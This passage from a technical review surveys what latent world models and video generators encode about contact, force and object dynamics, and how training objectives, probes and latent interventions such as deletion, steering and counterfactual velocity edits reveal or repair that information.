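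| Deleted component | Error increase, collision | Error increase, occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for that event | 0.0032 | 0.0071 |
| Random direction | 0.0014 | 0.0085 |
| Random subspace | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

Liu and Chen report the first row and its average margins over the controls, and the other rows are derived from these. Deleting the collision direction damaged predictions about 1.8 to 2.6 times as much as the controls did, and it raised the error in all nine models. The predictions therefore depend on something associated with collisions. For occlusion, deleting a random direction did more damage than deleting the chosen one, so the test does not isolate a representation of the hidden object.

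Even the collision result needs some caution. The models' ordinary error across the test sequences was 0.0001 to 0.00025. Deleting a random direction raised it by several times that amount, which suggests that the edited states lay well outside the range the models normally produce. The collision direction comes from a classifier of event types, so it could encode two objects approaching each other as easily as the contact itself. Liu and Chen also warn that the results do not show that a model trained on raw video would learn the same structure.

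### Predicting when contact will begin or end

A planner needs to predict whether an action will produce contact. *DyPES-VLA* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a robot policy, a model that chooses actions from camera images and an instruction. The policy condenses its input into 96 vectors. During training, an image generator must produce a future frame from these vectors alone, while a separate network turns them into actions. The generator is not needed when the robot runs.

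Li and colleagues froze the vectors and trained a linear probe on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. The probe had to predict whether contact would begin within the next eight steps for frames without contact, and whether it would end for frames with contact. Separating the two cases prevents a probe from succeeding just by repeating the current state. The second measure in the table, AUPRC, is more sensitive to false alarms when the event is rare.

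| Event | Measure | Policy trained without future frames | Policy trained with future frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact begins | AUROC | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Contact begins | AUPRC | 70.8% | 86.3% |
| Contact ends | AUROC | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Contact ends | AUPRC | 64.8% | 72.8% |

Predicting future frames makes upcoming contact easier to decode, especially its onset. But decoding scores are already high without future prediction, probably because the same vectors have to specify the robot's next eight actions. If the vectors encode that the gripper is about to close on a bowl, a probe can forecast contact from the robot's intended action. This would be useful to a controller, but it differs from predicting whether an arbitrary action chosen by a planner would lead to contact. The policy's success rate on LIBERO was only slightly higher with future prediction (98.0%) than without it (96.1%).

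### Which judgements a visual latent could support

None of these experiments used a latent to decide whether a robot had completed a task, so the consequences for planners and rewards can only be inferred.

A visual latent could probably support a coarse judgement of whether there is contact, if the contact point is visible and the force is more than slight. It would be much less reliable when the fingertip is hidden or the gap is a millimetre. It could probably also be used to predict that contact is about to begin, at least in familiar tasks where the robot's movement makes the outcome predictable. The evidence for this covers a window of eight steps, not the exact frame when contact begins.

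Grip force does not seem to be decodable from the frozen models tested so far. The evidence is indirect, because the wrist sensor in RH20T measures how hard the robot pushes or pulls on its surroundings. When two fingers squeeze an object from opposite sides, their forces cancel at the wrist. Still, grip force is likely to be harder to decode than the forces in these datasets, because a push tends to move something, while a tighter squeeze on a rigid object may change nothing visible.

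For the same reason, a latent probably could not show before the lift whether a grasp is secure or marginal. That depends on friction and on the balance of forces at the fingertips. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes an early stage of slip, which touch sensors are well suited to detecting, in which only part of the contact surface has come loose. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a real robot hand that relied on vision alone picked up its target in 14 of 25 attempts in cluttered scenes. Often, a poor grasp became apparent only when the lift failed.

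Once the robot lifts, the object's position shows whether the grasp held, because the object either rises with the gripper or stays behind. A robot can also move in ways that reveal a hidden property. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) examines three trials in which the model, without touch sensing, correctly classified an object's weight after loosening its grip and observing the object slip. A reward for secure grasping would therefore be more reliable if it scored frames from after a lift or a test pull rather than from the moment the fingers closed.

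## How the training objective decides what is kept

Many of the models in the force experiments had been trained on video full of contact, yet their latents encoded little about how hard objects were pushed. Limited visual evidence of force explains part of this, and the training loss may explain more. A JEPA's encoder also produces the prediction targets, so if it omits a variable, failing to predict that variable adds nothing to the loss.

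*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) proves this for a minimal case. Suppose that in some state a robot takes action $a_1$ with probability $p$ and otherwise takes $a_2$, which has a different outcome. If the encoder maps both outcomes to the same latent, the predictor reaches zero error by always outputting that latent. But a network that had to infer the action from the latents before and after would get identical inputs in both cases, so its best guess would be the average action, with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)\lVert a_1-a_2\rVert^2$.

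SIGReg does not prevent such omissions, because it requires latents to vary across a batch without specifying what they should vary with. In the two-ball scene described earlier, distances between latents depended on the ball that moves on its own, not on the ball the agent controls. Zhu and colleagues call this encoder lazy, to distinguish it from a collapsed one. Four-step plans made with the lazy encoder succeeded 1.1% of the time.

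### Losing the pusher and the objects

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report a more complete loss of information. They built SLIM, a top-down pushing benchmark with several small objects and two coloured zones in each scene. In their tests, LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of trials on Push-T but in only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM.

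The pusher in SLIM is about as small as the objects and rarely hits one. Under random actions, the T-shaped block in Push-T moved 27 pixels in 25 steps, while a SLIM object moved about 1 pixel. Ignoring SLIM's objects therefore only slightly increases an encoder's prediction error.

The repair is an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network $h$ to recover the action from two latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert h(\mathrm{sg}(z_t), \hat z_{t+1}) - a_t\rVert^2 .$$

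The first term trains the encoder to record whatever reveals the action. The second term trains the predictor to do the same, and its stop-gradient keeps it from changing the encoder. Strohm and colleagues discard $h$ after training, so planning takes the same amount of computation as before.

| Measure on SLIM | LeWorldModel | With inverse-dynamics loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error of an MLP probe for the pusher's position (a constant guess gives about 165 px) | 163 px | 8.5 px |
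| Variance of the predicted latent across 32 random actions, relative to its squared movement | 0.0004 | 0.56–0.61 |
| Error after a 10-step rollout, relative to true movement per step | 12.4 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Planning success | 0.3% | 34.8% |

The original model's rollout error is about what it would get by copying the current latent forward. Success was 29.8% with the first loss term alone, 1.0% with the second term alone (in a single training run), and 0.2% with both terms and shuffled actions. The benefit therefore comes mainly from changing the encoder, and it requires the correct actions.

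The repair is far from complete. The agent succeeded on 99% of scenes where it only had to move the pusher to a zone, 24% of straight pushes and 16% of pushes that needed steering. A policy that always moved in one well-chosen direction succeeded on 20% of the straight pushes and none of the steered ones, so the 16% is better evidence of deliberate pushing than the 24%.

Strohm and colleagues also varied how much of the frame responds to actions. Doubling the objects' radius left the share of pixels that change at 0.36% per predictor step, and LeWorldModel failed all 400 trials. Lighter, less damped objects and a larger, faster pusher raised the share to 1.10% and then 1.65%, and LeWorldModel's success rose to 10.0% and 53.0%. Some of that gain reflects an easier task, since the repaired model also improved, from 32.3% to 59.5%. But LeWorldModel's sensitivity to actions also recovered, to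 0.88 in both settings. An object's size in pixels seems to matter less than how many pixels change when the agent acts.

### Predictive Closure

Researchers have often explained such losses one feature at a time, by saying that JEPAs favour slow or predictable features. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that the objective selects features as a set. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the joint values of the features in a set $S$ at time $t$. The main result is that an ideally trained encoder represents

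$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent it and its entropy equals the amount the regulariser fixes for the latent. The predictive closure is the feasible set whose current values have the highest mutual information with its own next values.

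The regulariser fixes the latent's distribution $P$ and therefore its entropy, $H(P)$. The mutual information between successive latents is $H(P) - H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$, so it can rise only if the next latent becomes less uncertain given the current one. If prediction errors are Gaussian with the same variance in every dimension, that uncertainty falls exactly when the squared error does. Without the Gaussian assumption, training only raises a lower bound on this mutual information.

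A small example shows how this differs from ranking features. Suppose a traffic light is randomly red or green at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. A nearby shop sign is lit or unlit and keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Each of these three features carries one bit, and the latent can hold two bits.

The sign carries 0.53 bits about its own future, while the light and the cyclist each carry none about theirs, so ranking them individually would keep the sign. But the light's current colour determines the cyclist's next move, so the light and the cyclist together carry 1 bit about their joint future, compared with 0.53 for the sign paired with either of them. The objective therefore keeps the light and the cyclist, even though the light's next colour is unpredictable. With a second such sign, the two signs would carry 1.06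 bits together and displace the light and the cyclist, although those two would behave as before.

Levy and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as two terms:

$$H\big(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\big) + I\big(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\big).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after one knows the whole current observation $X_t$. The second, called predictive leakage, is the information about the set's future that the observation contains but the set does not. Keeping the light adds one bit to the first term and removes one from the second. A flickering pattern that predicts nothing only adds to the first. The formula also explains why a JEPA trained on Pong in earlier work encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball, since a fast-moving feature can add much more uncertainty per step.

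Levy and colleagues tested the predictions on collages of small photographs, using a latent of only three numbers. A random light became easier to decode when it had more influence over which photograph would change next. In another test, strengthening the link between two photographs made them easier to decode and made a competing pair harder to decode, even though that pair's own links stayed the same. These experiments support the predicted direction of the effects but provide little evidence about their size in a 192-number latent trained on robot data.

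SLIM fits the theory only partly. The coloured zones never move during an episode, so they are perfectly predictable and could fill the latent. But most objects also stay still most of the time, so their positions should be nearly as easy to keep. The probes could not recover them. The theory describes an optimum that training may not reach.

Levy and colleagues found that training a latent to reconstruct one photograph also made that photograph's predictive partner easier to decode. This suggests why the inverse-dynamics loss helped with objects as well as the pusher. The pusher's position helps predict where an object will go, so forcing the encoder to keep the pusher may also make the objects more useful to encode.

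### PokeWorld

Tan and colleagues changed inputs, targets and prediction horizons separately in PokeWorld, a simulated arena where a finger pushes a single object. The object's mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$ change between episodes but never affect its appearance. If $\mathbf v$ is the object's velocity, its acceleration is

$$\dot{\mathbf v} = \frac{\mathbf f_c + \mathbf f_w}{m} - \gamma\,\mathbf v .$$

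Here $\mathbf f_w$ is the force from a wall and $\mathbf f_c$ is the finger's push, which acts along the direction of contact. The push has strength $k\,d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is how far finger and object overlap. (The simulator also adds light damping during contact.)

Drag, mass and stiffness affect different parts of the motion. Drag sets how fast a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass: $|\mathbf v(t)| = |\mathbf v(0)|e^{-\gamma t}$. Mass sets how much a given push changes the velocity. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the force peak at impact and barely affects the motion afterwards.

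Tan and colleagues trained six models with the same data, architecture and compute. All receive 64-by-64 greyscale video and predict latents 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also receive the finger's own position and velocity ("pose" below) or its touch readings, and some must predict these signals 1 and 4 steps ahead. The table gives the R² of linear probes on 16-step windows that include contact. The last three rows are recovery references, the scores of a recurrent network trained to estimate each parameter directly from the recorded data.

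| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Video, pose, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Pose | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Video | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video | Pose, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Video, pose, touch | Pose, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| *Reference:* object's path from video | | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
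| *Reference:* the same plus pose and touch | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| *Reference:* true object state plus pose and touch | | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Tan and colleagues found that stiffness could be decoded from the model's latents when the model had to predict touch, but decoding stayed at chance when the model only received touch readings as input. MLP probes gave the same result. They also varied how heavily the touch loss weights contact frames. The R² for stiffness was 0.49 at a weight of 4, 0.31 at 1, 0.10 at 0.25 and 0.00 at 0.

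The squared-error training objective explains this pattern. A model minimises squared error by predicting the average outcome given what the latent contains, so encoding a parameter lowers the loss only if knowing it changes that average. Stiffness changes the expected force peak but hardly changes the expected next frame. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang and colleagues derive a similar result for velocity. When a latent comes from a single frame, the best one-step prediction averages over every velocity the object might have, so an object moving left and one moving right from the same position get the same prediction.

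Two models that receive only video scored higher than the video reference on stiffness (0.43 and 0.47, compared with −0.03), so the references are not upper limits. The reference network received the object's path and the actions but not the finger's path. The models could see the finger, so they may have inferred stiffness from how it slowed or rebounded.

Predicting further ahead makes motion matter more to the loss. Without drag, an object moving at 0.6 units per second travels 0.03 units in one step, a third of its radius, but 0.48 units in sixteen. In one setting, a video-only model that predicted just the next latent had an R² of 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35. Three next-step predictions with the same total weight reached only 0.34 and 0.18, so most of the gain came from the longer horizons.

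The jump from 0.05 to 0.90 depends on the regulariser. It occurred with a SIGReg weight of 0.1, the value LeWorldModel uses. With a weight of 0.02, the next-step model already had an R² of 0.85 for position, and longer horizons raised it to 0.99. Velocity improved more at this weight, from 0.30 to 0.64. A strong regulariser also lowered the R² for hidden parameters. In the model with every input and target, raising the weight from 0.02 to 0.1 reduced it from 0.49 to 0.30 for stiffness.

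### Forecasts that follow a parameter, and forecasts that misuse it

To test whether forecasts depend on a parameter, Tan and colleagues fit two regressions, one for the forecast $\hat y$ and one for the simulator's true outcome $y$. Both use the parameter $\theta$ as a predictor and hold the starting state and the other parameters fixed. The slope ratio is

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y\mid\theta}}{\beta_{y\mid\theta}} .$$

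If one more unit of drag shortens the true glide by 4 cm and the forecast glide by 3 cm, $S$ is 0.75. $S$ is 0 if the forecast does not change with drag, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

The model with every input and target shows that forecasts can follow a weakly readable variable. On pure glides, the recurrent network recovered drag with an R² of 0.99, and the linear probe fell well short of that. Yet the model's glide forecasts had a slope ratio of 1.04, although they were too short on average. One possible reason is that the model needs to know only how far the object will slide. In 16 steps (0.8 seconds), the distance is

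$$|\mathbf v(0)|\,\frac{1-e^{-0.8\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

so an object with the lowest drag slides 0.66 units per unit of initial speed and one with the highest slides 0.24. A latent could encode that distance directly without containing drag in a form that a linear probe can separate from speed.

The opposite happened with a model that also received the object's position and velocity and was trained on extra targets in which each parameter appears linearly. A linear probe recovered drag almost perfectly from this model on the same glides, but the model predicted longer glides as drag increased.

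The mismatch was milder for mass. The extra targets raised its R² from 0.10 to 0.48, but the slope ratio for the effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23. The error in the predicted effect, scaled so that predicting no effect scores 1, rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Both models did worse than always predicting the average effect from the training data, which would have scored 0.51.

Tan and colleagues then froze this model and trained new prediction heads on top of it. A head trained to match future latents had an error of 0.34, and giving it the true parameters barely helped (0.33). A head trained on the difference between the outcomes of two actions had an error of 0.19. They conclude that the head's training objective limits these predictions more than the latent's content does. But the lower error is not evidence that the head uses mass, because the same kind of head on the model without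 extra targets also had an error of 0.19, with a slope ratio for mass of only 0.06.

### The same test on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated the input and target comparison on RH20T, the real-robot dataset also used in the force experiments. They trained on 2,947 episodes from one robot and tested on 12 tasks absent from training. The measurements concern force, because RH20T does not record parameters such as mass.

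| Inputs | Extra prediction targets | R², current force | R², force 0.4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Video | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Video, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Video, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Video, pose, force (untrained network) | None | 0.91 | 0.38 |

An untrained network passes the force reading through almost intact. After training without a force target, the probe can no longer recover the reading, but adding the target preserves it. For future force, the fully trained model matches a recurrent network trained on the raw sensor history, which scored 0.46.

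The RH20T results only partly replicate those from PokeWorld. In PokeWorld, predicting touch made stiffness decodable from video alone, but on RH20T the video-only model with a force target had an R² below 0. Small greyscale images from a single camera may show too little. The model without extra targets still encoded the gripper's position with an R² of 0.96, so not every input needs its own target.

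### Remedies and their costs

**Physical-state targets** are the most direct remedy. Zhu and colleagues trained a small auxiliary network to predict the positions and sizes of objects from the latent. They encoded these targets as sums of sines and cosines so that the order of identical balls doesn't matter. With one independent ball, the success rate rose from 1.1% to 92.4% on four-step plans and from 0% to 62.1% on eight-step plans. On Push-T, where the encoder was not lazy, it rose only from 91.2% to 95.2%.

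This method needs a bounding box for every relevant object during training, which Zhu and colleagues took from the simulator. It also requires someone to decide in advance which objects are relevant. The correlation between latent distance and the independent ball's movement also fell slightly, from 0.423 to 0.325.

Better probe scores are weak evidence that state targets work. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) points out that training a latent to predict a variable almost guarantees a better probe score for that variable. In *JEPA-x* (2026), regressing pose from the latent raised the R² for object position from 0.978 to 0.991. The method the paper proposes trains the visual latents to predict those of a second network that receives physical state. This made future latents easier to predict in all four environments without changing the R², but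 control improved only on some tasks.

**Action-sensitive losses** such as inverse dynamics need no labels beyond the recorded actions, but they may provide little training signal for the encoder if past observations already predict those actions. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) proves that if past observations explain a share $R_H^2$ of the variance $V$ in the actions, the next latent can reduce the inverse-dynamics error by at most $(1-R_H^2)V$. When that share is 90%, as it might be in recordings of a consistent expert, the reduction is at most a tenth of the variance. The paper instead trains the model to pick out the executed action from plausible alternatives.

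Training on inverse dynamics also tends to keep what the action changes immediately. Strohm and colleagues cite a finding that this training fails to preserve the block's orientation in Push-T, because single actions barely rotate the block. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes another problem with its own added loss, which trains on the effects of small perturbations to commands. If a command reflects something the model's frames don't show, this loss can move the model away from the best fit to its data.

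Varied actions help too. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove in *I Act Therefore I Am* that a JEPA with a suitable objective can recover each of $d$ state variables in its own latent coordinate. The proof requires that each frame reveal the full state and that at least $2d+1$ actions change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. In simulation, a score for how well coordinates matched variables rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty. Push-T would need 11 such actions in every state, but it doesn't have them when the pusher is too far from the block for any action to affect how the block moves.

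**Paired interventions** show the model two futures of the same state. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the simulator's full state and run it once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the futures is due to the action. The effect loss trains the model to predict that difference:

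$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (\hat z^{\,a} - \hat z^{\,a_\varnothing}) - (z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The control model trains on the same pairs but treats the two members of each pair as separate examples, which isolates the benefit of comparing them. Fine-tuning LeWorldModel with the effect loss on Push-T lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4%. Each model's error is measured in its own latent units, so errors decoded into block movement are better evidence. The decoded errors fell by 13.5% when Resani and Shi trained and tested on natural action sequences. But a model trained on artificial action pairs did 3% worse than the control on natural actions that moved the block.

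In CausalWorld, where a simulated robot finger pushes a block, training from scratch with the effect loss lowered effect error by about 20% when mass and friction changed, but raised ordinary prediction error by 51% to 53%. Fine-tuning an existing model with the effect loss changed ordinary error by only −4% to +2%, but lowered effect error under changed physics by 13%.

The method needs two runs for each pair and a simulator that can restore its state exactly, including contacts and random numbers. A real robot cannot repeat a moment that precisely. State targets are easier to obtain outside simulation because an object detector can supply approximate bounding boxes, and inverse dynamics targets are easier still.

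Evidence is mixed on whether training on pairs of futures improves planning. When Resani and Shi added paired training to an existing LeWorldModel planner, its success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) reports that paired training raised success on Cube by 8 points for PLDM and by 3 for another model. In the same paper, paired training also did better than training with state targets or inverse dynamics on probes for the effects of actions in TwoRoom and Push-T.

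## Whether the model's computation uses the state it carries

In PokeWorld, some forecasts changed correctly with an object's drag, but that comparison could not show which part of the latent was responsible. Intervening on the latent itself can show this. Removing part of the latent is the weakest test, because the model only has to get worse. Steering is a stricter test, because the output has to change in a particular way. The strictest test is to make one edit and see whether the model follows the trajectory that physics would produce from the edited state.

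### Deleting position from Wan 2.2

Jain and Wu trained probes on Wan 2.2 at 30 layers and five noise levels, or 150 combinations. The table gives R² on the test videos, first averaged over all combinations and then for the best one.

| Variable | Linear, average | Linear, best | MLP, average | MLP, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Orientation | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
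| Velocity | −14.96 | −1.50 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Acceleration | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Angular velocity | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Linear probes also detected contact, with an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 on an untrained network. Probes could read both position and contact from the first layer.

An R² of −15 means that the squared error was 16 times the variance of the velocities. The linear velocity probes therefore fitted badly, and their scores are weak evidence that Wan doesn't encode velocity. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) recovered a rolling ball's speed and direction accurately from Wan 2.1, a related model with 14 billion parameters. They tuned the penalty on their probes' weights, and their task was easier. Their videos showed a single ball from above, whereas Jain and Wu probed for the velocity at each moment,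 in cluttered rooms and from many camera angles.

The position score may be inflated, because a probe could get part of it by identifying the room. The target is an object's position in world coordinates, and the tables and floors that objects land on have different coordinates in different rooms. Subtracting each room's average position before training the probe would show how much of the score comes from identifying the room.

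For the intervention, Jain and Wu added noise to 100 clips and ran them through Wan. They removed the position directions from every token at one layer and measured the rise in the denoising loss, the error in the model's estimate of how to turn the noisy latents back into video. They repeated this for each layer at three noise levels. Of the two controls described earlier, one removes the same number of random directions and the other removes the same amount of variance.

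| What the edit removes | Rise in loss, later layers run as usual | Rise in loss, edited latents go straight to the output step |
|---|---|---|
| Position directions | 0.602 | 1.229 |
| Components with equal variance | 0.023 | 0.055 |
| Random directions | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Removing the position directions raised the loss 26 times as much as the equal-variance control and 50 times as much as the random one. It had the largest effect in every clip and, on average, at every layer. It raised the loss only about half as much when the later layers ran as usual, so those layers may be able to rebuild some of what the edit removes. Esmati and colleagues also found some influence well beyond the early layers when they disturbed the smallest Wan model one layer at a time in 180 scenes.

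The gap is too large to dismiss, but the equal-variance control does not account for two differences. First, the edit removes each token's entire component along the chosen directions, including any constant shared by all tokens, which variance does not measure. Second, the control matches the variance of averages over the tokens that cover an object, but the edit also changes background tokens. If the directions also identify the room, deleting them could damage the walls and furniture as much as the object's position.

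The loss cannot show whether the model uses this state, because it rises both when the model puts an object in the wrong place and when it gets a wall's colour wrong. Scoring the object's location in finished videos would be more informative. In Jain and Wu's one result about motion, the error in objects' generated 3D paths fell by about a fifth after they trained all of Wan's main network on simulated videos, and the linear probe's R² for position rose from 0.71 to 0.79. But both could have improved without one causing the other, and the probes used the same videos as the training.

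In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined finished videos from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, mainly using one prompt about a basketball that falls and bounces. They focused on attention heads, small units that here link regions of the video to words in the prompt. In many heads, attention to the word "basketball" settled on the ball's eventual path within the first 5 of 50 denoising steps.

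Silencing the few heads that both traced the path and contributed strongly to the model's output made the ball's trajectory collapse. Silencing a larger group that did not trace the path changed the ball's size but barely affected its motion, provided the heads in the first two layers stayed on. Some heads traced the path clearly but contributed very little to the output, so a researcher who looked only for the path in the attention maps would have wrongly counted them as part of the mechanism.

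### Shifting the ball and paddle in IRIS

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studies two models that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. The table gives R² for Breakout at each model's best layer, with the linear probe first and the MLP second.

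| Variable | Linear probe on raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and score from the pixels, so decoding them from the model is no evidence of learning. The ball is more informative, but a probe on the part of IRIS that converts frames into tokens already recovers the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83. The part that predicts the future raises this only to 0.85.

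Zhang then steered IRIS during Breakout by shifting the latents at layer 5 a distance $\alpha$ along $\hat w$, a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. Zhang measured the effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the shift for the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and for the paddle. The experiment did not include DIAMOND, so the evidence for that model comes from probes alone.

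Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations, but almost any direction could produce this correlation. For small edits, the divergence is approximately

$$D(\alpha) \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^\top F\,\hat w,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the latent. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the shift along any direction that affects the output at all. Evenly spaced numbers starting from zero have a correlation of $\sqrt{15/16}$, or 0.97, with their own squares. The height of the curve would be more informative than its shape, but Zhang did not compare the probe directions with random ones.

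At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was only 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, whereas replacing the most important of the 16 tokens gave more than 1. If 0.002 is an average over a frame's tokens, in natural-log units, the edit moved at most about 3% of the probability to different tokens. Moving the ball from one cell of the token grid to another would change two of the 16 tokens, or about 12%, so the edit can't have done that in most cases. The larger figure for the paddle may not mean that IRIS relies on the paddle more, because a shift of 40 may be a much greater distance for the paddle than for the ball.

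The measurement would also be the same whether the predicted ball moved left, moved right or disappeared, so the experiment shows that the predictions differ but not that they match the intended state. Turning the predicted tokens back into an image and measuring the ball's position would test whether they match.

### Reversing a ball in generated video

Kneifl and colleagues did check whether the generated video changed as intended. They trained probes to tell leftward from rightward rolling in Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, with a separate weight vector for each token. They then generated videos from random seeds that normally produce a ball rolling left. During the noisiest part of generation, they pushed each token towards its own vector for rightward motion.

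The edit reversed the ball's direction in some videos from each of the three models. It did so more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion, which worked for 30% of seeds in Wan, 1.7% in CogVideoX and 4% in Open-Sora. The control edit, which pushed towards leftward motion, did not reverse the ball in any video. This is much stronger evidence than the IRIS result, because the outcome is visible motion and the control is an edit of the same form.

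It is less clear whether the edit changed a variable for direction. A ball rolling right covers different tokens from one rolling left, and each token has its own steering vector, so the edit might have worked by adding a ball along the right-hand path. When Kneifl and colleagues added one shared vector to all tokens, steering failed, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They have not managed to steer other properties.

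Steering experiments on video encoders have tested less. The experiments on V-JEPA 2's direction code and on physical plausibility measured the effect of steering with another probe or a classifier, rather than checking whether a forecast changed.

### A velocity edit that lasts twelve steps

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the most demanding test. Its model simulates two discs moving in a square arena. The inputs are noisy positions and velocities rather than video, and the model receives them in the first five frames and again at the frame where the edit takes place, usually frame 7. The latent has 192 numbers.

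The edit is meant to answer questions such as "what if this disc were moving slightly faster to the right?" Liu and Chen build it as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,024 pairs of trajectories with the same history, changing one velocity component of one disc at frame 7 in the second member of each pair. Subtract the first latent from the second.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions that best capture these differences. They form the columns of a matrix $U_r$.
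3. Fit a linear map $f$, with an offset, that takes the original physical state $s$ and the requested velocity change $e$ and estimates how far to move along each direction.
4. In a new case, edit the latent once:

$$z' = z + U_r\, f(s, e).$$

The model then runs for 12 steps without further observations or corrections, and Liu and Chen compare the result with a simulation that starts from the changed velocity. To pass, a case must meet thresholds on five measures, which cover the edited velocity, quantities such as the distance between the discs, the later trajectory, the variables that should not have changed, and consistency with the simulator's laws.

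A trained network passes if at least 80% of cases pass both among trajectories without contact and among those in which the unedited discs collide. It must also meet limits on the median errors and pass the controls. The replication rule requires at least two of three networks to pass. On the development networks, one and two directions were too few, and four was the next number tested. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained networks.

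| New network | Cases passed, no contact | Cases passed, contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

The result met the two-of-three rule. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or frame did not produce the requested future. The edit fitted at frame 7 also met the rule when applied unchanged at frames 5, 6, 8 and 9. A later test used the same four directions to change both velocity components of one disc, and the median network passed 90% of cases.

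The thresholds are fairly loose, however. The requested changes in velocity were 0.066, 0.132 and 0.264. On Liu and Chen's error scale, an otherwise perfect model that did not change the velocity at all would miss the edited value by about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.70. The threshold for cases without contact is 0.39, so such a model could pass this check for the two smaller changes. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the largest change and from the requirement that 80% of cases pass.

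The position test had a similar problem. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and left the velocities unchanged. The intended edit passed the rollout check in all three development networks, but so did a random edit and no edit. None of the networks passed the control for editing the wrong disc. Even the largest shift was smaller than a disc's radius (0.25), and ignoring it would give an error of at most 0.36 on the same scale. These failed controls mean that the result can't be attributed to the intended edit, but they aren't evidence that the latent lacks position information.

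### Why four directions were enough

Part of the answer is that the edits could change only four input numbers, the horizontal and vertical velocities of the two discs. If $J$ is the matrix of the latent's sensitivities to those inputs, a small change produces

$$\Delta z \approx J e .$$

$J$ has four columns, so if it varied little between states, four directions would capture nearly all the differences. Liu and Chen caution that their four directions need not correspond to named variables and that four is not the true dimension of the model's state.

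The network's design also keeps the differences compact. A new observation directly updates only 16 of the latent's 192 numbers for each disc. The others come from earlier frames, which are the same in both members of a pair, so changing one disc's velocity can affect only 16 numbers at the moment of the edit. At the next step, the network uses those 16 to update the rest of the latent and then replaces them. Liu and Chen estimate that only 1.6% of the edit's squared effect remains in the original four directions after one step.

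Training may also have helped, because half of the training examples contained an abrupt change in velocity like the ones in the test. Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction edit on networks trained without such examples, although those networks could often predict the consequences of a velocity change when they received the new velocity as an input.

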